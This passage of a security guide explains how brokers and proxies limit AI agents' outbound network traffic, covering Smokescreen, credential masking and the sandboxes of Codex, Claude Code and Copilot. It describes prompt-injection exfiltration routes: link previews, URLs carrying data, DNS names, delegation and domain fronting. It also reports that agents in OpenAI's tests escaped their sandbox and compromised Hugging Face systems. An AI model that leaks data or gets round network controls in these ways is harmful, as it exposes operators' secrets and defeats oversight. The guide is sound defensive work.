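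A broker that inspects only destinations will miss this. Suppose the price-comparison agent posts its report in the company's Slack channel, and a hostile page has led it to include such a link. The agent's request goes to Slack, which the operator has approved. Slack's servers then contact the outsider's site from a network where the company has no firewall or log.

Anthropic's sample MCP server for Slack had this problem. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* explains that Slack's previews could send data outside the company even if an operator had restricted the server to one private channel and reasonably concluded that nothing the agent posted would leave. Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later without patching it, though Rehberger couldn't tell whether the report was the reason. People were still downloading it more than 14,000 times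 a week.

NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which the security company VulnCheck assigned. Rehberger estimated the severity at 7.5. The danger varies a lot between installations, because an agent that reads only trusted material and holds no secrets has little to leak.

A program that posts to Slack can turn off previews for links and media with two settings, and Rehberger confirmed that this stopped the requests. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found the same exposure in OpenClaw, a popular agent, when people used it through Telegram with the default settings. OpenClaw also has a setting that turns previews off. In both products the safe setting existed but wasn't the default, as with the rebinding protection in MCP's software kits.

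A person can still click the link when previews are off. The broker can reduce that risk by applying its URL rules to links in outgoing messages as well as to pages the agent fetches. It would then remove a link to an unknown site, or a supplier URL with an unfamiliar addition, before the message reached Slack.

Email can cause the same kind of leak. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. The messages could include images from outside websites, and opening a message sent a request to each site. OpenAI's advice to administrators who use Lockdown Mode also applies here. They should not let an agent write to an app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't be able to see any effect of what it writes.

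## How a broker handles a request and where it can fail

The repairs described so far protect only the code that contains them. JPMorgan's documentation server checked addresses in only one of its two fetching tools, and Microsoft fixed a redirect fault in some of its AI products but left it in another. Agents make such gaps more likely, because an agent may use a dozen tools by different developers and can often write a new one itself.

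In July, Shopware (2026), which makes software for online shops, recorded how it chose a check for webhook addresses. It considered inspecting the download library's history of redirects, but that history is available only after the library has sent the redirected request. It also considered accepting bare IP addresses that pass a range check, but decided that there were too many ways to write an IP address and chose to require a domain name by default. In a company with thirty fetching tools, the developer of each one would need to be this careful.

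The hosting company Fly recommends a shared proxy instead. *You should know about Server-Side Request Forgery* explains that developers can then stop worrying about every URL their code contacts, because the proxy blocks requests to internal addresses. When researchers find a new fault, the company also only has to fix it in one place.

### A route that programs can't avoid

Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Some programs ignore these settings, and an agent that runs code can change them or connect without the proxy. The operator therefore has to remove every route to the network except the proxy.

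Claude Code can make a proxy the only route to the network for the shell commands its agent runs. On Linux, according to Anthropic, each command runs in a sandbox with its own network namespace, a private copy of the machine's networking that has no connection to the real network. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so a command that ignores the proxy settings can't connect at all. In a cloud, an operator can get a similar result with firewall rules that let the agent's machine contact only the broker.

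An easy test is to run a program in the agent's environment with the proxy settings removed. If the program still reaches the internet, the agent can bypass the broker. The test should include DNS lookups, which let programs in AWS's supposedly isolated Code Interpreter exchange data with outsiders.

### Stripe's Smokescreen

The payment company Stripe built a broker of this kind, an open-source proxy called Smokescreen, before AI agents were common. Stripe sends webhooks to addresses that its customers choose, so a customer could try to use them to scan Stripe's internal network. Most of the company's outbound traffic now goes through Smokescreen, according to the proxy's documentation.

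To send a request, a program connects to Smokescreen, presents a certificate that identifies it, and names the destination host. Smokescreen checks the host against the rules for that program, looks up the host's IP address, and refuses any address that isn't public. It then opens the connection and passes data in both directions. With HTTPS, the program and the remote server encrypt this data, so Smokescreen can see the host and port but not the rest of the URL.

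This arrangement, called a tunnel, also helps with redirects. If a page redirects the program to another host, the program has to request a new connection from Smokescreen, which checks the new host like any other.

An operator can choose how strictly Smokescreen applies each program's list of hosts. In "enforce" mode it blocks any host that isn't on the list. In "report" mode it allows the connection but logs a warning, and in "open" mode it allows everything. Report mode is useful for a new agent because a week of warnings shows which hosts its work requires. However, the list blocks nothing during that week.

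Stripe warns that a list of forbidden host names doesn't block the machines behind those names, and recommends allowlists where possible. The Go vulnerability database and MITRE's *Smokescreen SSRF via deny list bypass* each also record a bug that let requests bypass the list. Stripe fixed these bugs in Smokescreen versions 0.0.3 and 0.0.4.

Fly found it a burden to issue a certificate to every program, so its version of Smokescreen uses a shared password. In Fly's example, every program with the password gets the same permissions. That is enough to block requests to internal addresses, because that rule applies to every program. But an operator who wants the price-comparison agent to reach only cardboard suppliers has to distinguish it from other programs.

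Stripe now uses Smokescreen for its agents. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (ai-era.pages.dev, 2026) summarises a March talk by Andrew Bullen, Stripe's head of AI security. Stripe can easily identify its agents because they all use language models and the company routs that traffic through a known proxy. It tags those services, and an automatic check prevents developers from giving a tagged service outside access without an extra review.

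Connections to other companies' MCP servers go through a second Stripe proxy, Toolshed. Its rules can stop an agent from writing to a Google document outside Stripe's own account, whereas a list of hosts can't distinguish that document from one inside the account. Bullen acknowledged that a gap remains because agents increasingly write their own code and contact services without using any declared tool. Stripe was working on a proxy for all connections out of those agents' sandboxes.

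### The order of checks

A broker for agents has more to do than Smokescreen, because it may hold passwords and has to take account of what the agent knows. It can handle a request in this order:

1. Identify the agent and the task it is working on.
2. Parse the URL once, and reject it if the parts are unclear.
3. Compare the scheme, host and port with the rules for that task.
4. Look up the host name and check every address in the answer.
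5. Connect to one of the checked addresses.
6. Add a credential if the current host is entitled to one, and send the request.
7. If the server replies with a redirect, return to step 2 with the new URL.
8. Limit the reply before returning it to the agent.
9. Log the request, the decision and the reason.

The broker should check a hostname against its rules before looking it up, because the lookup itself sends a message to the domain's owner. Otherwise, an agent could leak data by putting it in the name of a host it had no permission to contact.

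The broker should identify the task as well as the machine, since the same agent may compare prices in the morning and handle staff records in the afternoon. One way is to issue a separate certificate or token for each task. Syed describes how an agent can hand work to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. The broker should apply the original task's rules to both agents, or a hostile page could bypass those rules by prompting the first agent to delegate.

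Limits on size and time keep a single page from tying up the broker. The broker can also remove parts of the reply that the agent doesn't need, such as login cookies. When Claude Code blocks a request, it names the blocked host in the command's result, which helps the agent find another way to do its work. But detailed errors can reveal which internal machines exist, as they do in blind SSRF, and an agent may repeat them to an outsider. A broker on a company network can return a plain refusal and keep the details in its log.

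Syed recommends structured logs that show who made each tool call. A log entry in *Smokescreen*, Fly's guide to its version of the proxy, includes the decision and the rule behind it. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request from its Copilot agent, a warning with the address and the command appears alongside the agent's proposed code change, where a reviewer is likely to read it. For the price-comparison agent, a blocked request to the stock database might be the first sign that a supplier's page contains hostile instructions.

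### Three requests from the price-comparison agent

Suppose the broker lets this agent contact only hosts that belong to the company's suppliers. The agent requests a supplier's price list, then the company's stock database, and finally a supplier's page whose URL contains the price the company currently pays.

| Check | Supplier's price list | Stock database | Supplier's page with the company's price in the URL |
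|---|---|---|---|
| Host rules | Passes | Refused | Passes |
| Address lookup | Public | Not reached | Public |
| Credential | Supplier's password added | Not reached | Supplier's password added |
| Redirects | None | Not reached | None |
| Result | Page returned | Request blocked | Page returned and data leaked |

The host rules allow the first request, and the later checks confirm that the approved name resolves to a public address. The host rules refuse the second request if the agent uses the database's own name. If an approved supplier points its name at the database, the host rules will allow the request, so the address check has to refuse it. The address check would also have to refuse the second request if the operator let the agent visit any public site, because no list of hosts would block it.

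No check on the address can show whether the third request is legitimate. Suppose the URL ends in "size=40". The agent may want boxes 40 centimetres wide, or a hostile page may have told it to report that the company pays 40 cents a box. The URL is the same in both cases, so the broker would have to know why the model wrote the number to tell them apart.

Because this task includes a confidential spreadsheet, the operator can have the broker accept only URLs from a list made without access to the spreadsheet, as OpenAI does with its index of public URLs. That blocks most URLs the model has altered. But if the supplier already had public pages for every size from 1 to 100, the agent could still leak the price by choosing which page to request. Keeping the spreadsheet away from the agent is more reliable than any rule about URLs.

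A tunnel like Smokescreen's knows even less. It has only the host and port, which are the same for the first and third requests.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Anthropic suggests running a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to each request. The agent can then use a service without having a credential it could reveal.

Claude Code can hide secrets from the commands an agent runs, a feature Anthropic calls masking. The operator marks an environment variable or file as secret, and the agent's commands receive a placeholder instead. When a command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. If instructions on a hostile page lead the agent to send the value to an unapproved host, that host receives only the placeholder.

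The operator should name the hosts that may receive each credential. If the operator names none, the proxy sends the real value to any host on the allowlist that receives the placeholder, so one supplier could obtain another supplier's password. Anthropic sensibly ignores masking settings in a project's own files, because the settings in a project downloaded from a stranger could otherwise make the proxy send credentials to the stranger's server.

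Masking requires the proxy to decrypt requests, which it doesn't do by default. If the operator forgets to turn decryption on, the placeholder reaches the remote server and the login fails, but no secret leaks.

Some services need more than substitution. AWS requests carry a signature calculated from the request's contents and a secret key, so the proxy has to calculate a new signature with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads, so those fail. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks access to a masked file altogether, so tools that log in with that file stop working.

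Hiding a password from the agent also doesn't stop the agent from using it. If the supplier's site accepts orders, a hostile review could lead the agent to place one, and the broker would add the password as usual, making it a confused deputy. The broker can reduce this risk by adding the password only to GET requests for the trade price list, since the task never requires an order.

Model Context Protocol guidance forbids a related mistake called token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it. The receiving service might then attribute the request to the wrong party, and its logs would be misleading. A broker should follow the same rule and use its own credential for each service.

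### Network controls in three coding agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub offer network controls for their coding agents, but their defaults differ considerably. Codex cloud is the version of OpenAI's agent that runs on OpenAI's machines, and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a customer's code on GitHub's machines.

| | Codex cloud | Claude Code's sandbox | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
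| Default | No internet access while the agent works | Sandbox off; once on, its allowlist starts empty | Firewall on, with a recommended allowlist |
| Limit on methods | Optional; can permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | None described | None described |
| Outside the control | Setup scripts | Web and file tools, local MCP servers, hooks | MCP servers, setup steps |

Codex has the safest default for a customer who never opens the settings, because internet access is off until the customer turns it on. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, customers who turn it on can start with an empty allowlist, allow every site, or choose a preset of about 70 domains that programmers often need. The preset includes google.com and github.com, where strangers can also have accounts. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak out.

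Customers can also restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that normally read information without changing it. OpenAI illustrates the danger of internet access with a hostile bug report that makes the agent send out private data in a POST request. The restriction would block that request, but it wouldn't stop the price-comparison agent from leaking prices in a URL.

On a user's own computer, Codex's default mode also keeps network access off for commands, and OpenAI offers a proxy with rules for permitted and forbidden domains. OpenAI says its internal policy for Codex permits expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Web searches use only OpenAI's stored copies of pages.

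Claude Code's permission rules still apply when the sandbox is off, but nothing enforces them at the network level. With the sandbox on, Claude Code normally asks before a command contacts a new host. If the user has chosen to bypass permission prompts, it doesn't ask, and commands can contact hosts outside the allowlist unless the operator sets a strict allowlist. The agent can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, unless an administrator forbids it.

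After approving a host name, Claude Code's proxy looks it up and refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to link-local addresses, including that of the cloud metadata service. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address an approved name resolved to. The check still permits private networks so that programmers can reach their company's internal sites. This is too lenient for the price-comparison agent, because the stock database is on such a network. Claude Code's proxy also skips the check when it sends traffic through a corporate proxy, which looks up the name itself and therefore needs its own check.

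Anthropic warns that any setup with outside network access can leak data the agent can read. *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced Anthropic's sandbox, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".

GitHub turns its firewall on by default and allows access to the hosts that programmers commonly use to download software. Customers can add a whole domain or limit an entry to one part of a site, which helps when a company shares a host with outsiders. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to manage these settings across an organisation. By default, the settings are still set separately for each repository, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). GitHub cautions that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

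The gaps in coverage matter more than the differences in defaults. If the price-comparison agent reached the suppliers through a local MCP server, neither Claude Code's sandbox nor Copilot's firewall would limit that server's requests. An operator can cover these gaps by running the whole agent, including its tools, inside a container or virtual machine that can reach the network only through the broker. Anthropic recommends much the same for anyone who wants a single boundary around all of Claude Code's processes.

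### What the MCP documents require

Syed's draft sets out SSRF rules for MCP servers that accept URLs, such as a page-fetching tool. The MCP project's own guidance covers MCP clients, the part of an agent's software that connects to MCP servers. During login, a client fetches several addresses that the server supplies for OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an account. A malicious server can supply an internal address and so direct the client's request there.

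| | Syed's draft | MCP's security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Address check | Required, at the time of connection | Recommended, with a warning about DNS rebinding |
| Redirects | Not followed by default; each one must pass the same check | Each one should pass the same check |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Recommended, in the operating system or container | Recommended, through a proxy such as Smokescreen |
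| Standing | One person's draft, with an expiry date of 3 December 2026 | The project's published advice |

The draft's rules are stricter, but they have no authority because Syed submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual. Syed tested the accompanying scanner only on deliberately vulnerable examples and left tests on real servers for later.

The MCP guidance is more authoritative. It requires clients that run on a server to consider SSRF and put suitable protections in place, but most of the details are only recommendations. It also advises developers not to write their own code for checking IP addresses, because such code often misses unusual notations, a problem that also worried Shopware.

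The July version of the specification itself (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that authorization servers, which handle logins, consider the risk of SSRF when they fetch a document describing a client. A developer could follow this advice and still release a page-fetching tool with no address check. Both documents focus on where a request goes, and their SSRF rules don't cover private data in a URL that an agent is allowed to open.

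### The broker as a target

A broker has internet access and may hold passwords for many services. Other systems trust its network position, so internal machines that refuse the agent's connections may accept the broker's. An outsider who exploits a flaw in the broker could therefore gain more than by taking over any single agent.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its internal cybersecurity tests in July exploited a shared package repository, gained internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since added controls to keep high-risk programs off the internet, designed so that compromising one program, or a service that supports it, would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. The company is also adding more isolated sandboxes for code that models write and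 using its models to test the network's boundaries with simulated attacks. By late August, some research had resumed under the new controls, while other work was waiting for upgrades.

OpenAI describes the purpose of these network controls more than their design, but the purpose is a good one for any operator to adopt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. An operator should therefore assume that a capable agent may attack the broker itself, even if no outsider has told it to.

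The simplest precaution is to limit what the broker can reach. The price-comparison agent's broker needs only the suppliers' sites, so it can run on a separate network with no route to the stock database. A firewall outside the broker can enforce this even if someone takes over the broker. The broker's machine needs no cloud role for this task, and its administrators can manage it through a connection that agents can't use. Requiring IMDSv2 tokens on that machine would be a further safeguard.

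Keeping the broker simple also helps. Software that stores files, processes uploads or converts documents has more places for a flaw than a program that only checks and forwards connections. If the company also needs a package repository, it should treat the repository as a second broker and restrict its network access in the same way.

### Broken tasks

Allowing traffic out only through a proxy blocks some legitimate work. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers and plain SSH (a tool for logging in to remote machines) ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an approved host. Docker, which many programmers use to run software in containers, doesn't work in the sandbox at all.

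These failures can be hard to diagnose. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that Codex couldn't reach hosts they had allowed. The error looked to them like an ordinary network fault, but one reply explained that the program had to use the proxy setting.

Anthropic's usual remedy for a program that can't work in the sandbox is to run it outside, with the user's full access and no network limits. Each exception should be as narrow as possible, because the agent may be able to edit a script that the user has exempted. An operator who plans to use a broker can avoid some of these exceptions by choosing tools that support proxies.

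### Approval fatigue

Asking a person about each new host works well for a few unusual requests. But a coding agent may contact dozens of hosts in a day, and people soon stop reading the questions. Bullen's talk showed Claude Code's permission prompts repeatedly interrupting the user until the user turned them off.

Stripe tries to have agents ask people less often. Bullen described collecting questions that can wait, so the agent can continue and a person can review them together. The agent can also go ahead with actions that are easy to reverse, and the person can undo them later. Neither idea helps much with outgoing data, because nobody can undo a leak. Stripe also gives agents a search tool that uses OpenAI's stored results, so the agents don't have to contact websites. Bullen conceded that their queries then go to OpenAI, so Stripe has to trust OpenAI with them.

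Claude Code's auto mode replaces some user prompts with review by a second model. The agent lists the hosts that a command needs, and the second model reviews the list together with the command. Approval covers only that command. This spares the user many interruptions, but access again depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Hosts that the operator has explicitly forbidden remain blocked, so operators can keep fixed rules for the most dangerous destinations.

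A good allowlist is a safer way to reduce the number of approval prompts. The price-comparison agent visits the same suppliers each week, so the employee should rarely need to approve anything. An unexpected prompt would then be unusual enough that the employee would read it.

### Encrypted traffic

A broker that only opens a tunnel can't check the path, the method or the data in an HTTPS request. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), when users limit Codex to read-only methods, the proxy refuses connections through SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because it can't determine what an encrypted connection is doing.

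A tunnel also relies on the program to name its destination truthfully. Anthropic warns of domain fronting, in which a program gives the proxy an approved host name but reaches a different site through the encrypted connection. Anthropic's default proxy can't detect this.

The broker can avoid both problems by decrypting each request, checking it and encrypting it again for the remote server. The agent's environment must then trust a certificate that the broker controls, and some programs reject such certificates. Decryption also makes the broker a more valuable target, because the broker can read every password and private page that passes through. A tunnel is probably enough for an agent that installs packages from two public hosts and holds no secrets. The price-comparison agent needs decryption because its broker has to add a password and compare full URLs.

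### One point of failure

If every request goes through one broker, a fault in the broker can stop every agent. Heavy agent traffic alone can cause an outage, and on 4 July it put OpenAI's shared package repository out of service. Smokescreen can limit requests per second and open tunnels, but it sets neither limit by default. Running two brokers with the same rules protects against one crashing, but a mistake in the rules would affect both.

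The operator also has to decide what happens when the broker is unavailable. Blocking all traffic stops the agents' work. Allowing direct connections removes the protection, so an attacker might try to make the broker fail. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if its sandbox can't start, but administrators can make it refuse to start instead. Refusing is an easy choice for the price-comparison agent, because the company can wait a day for box prices.
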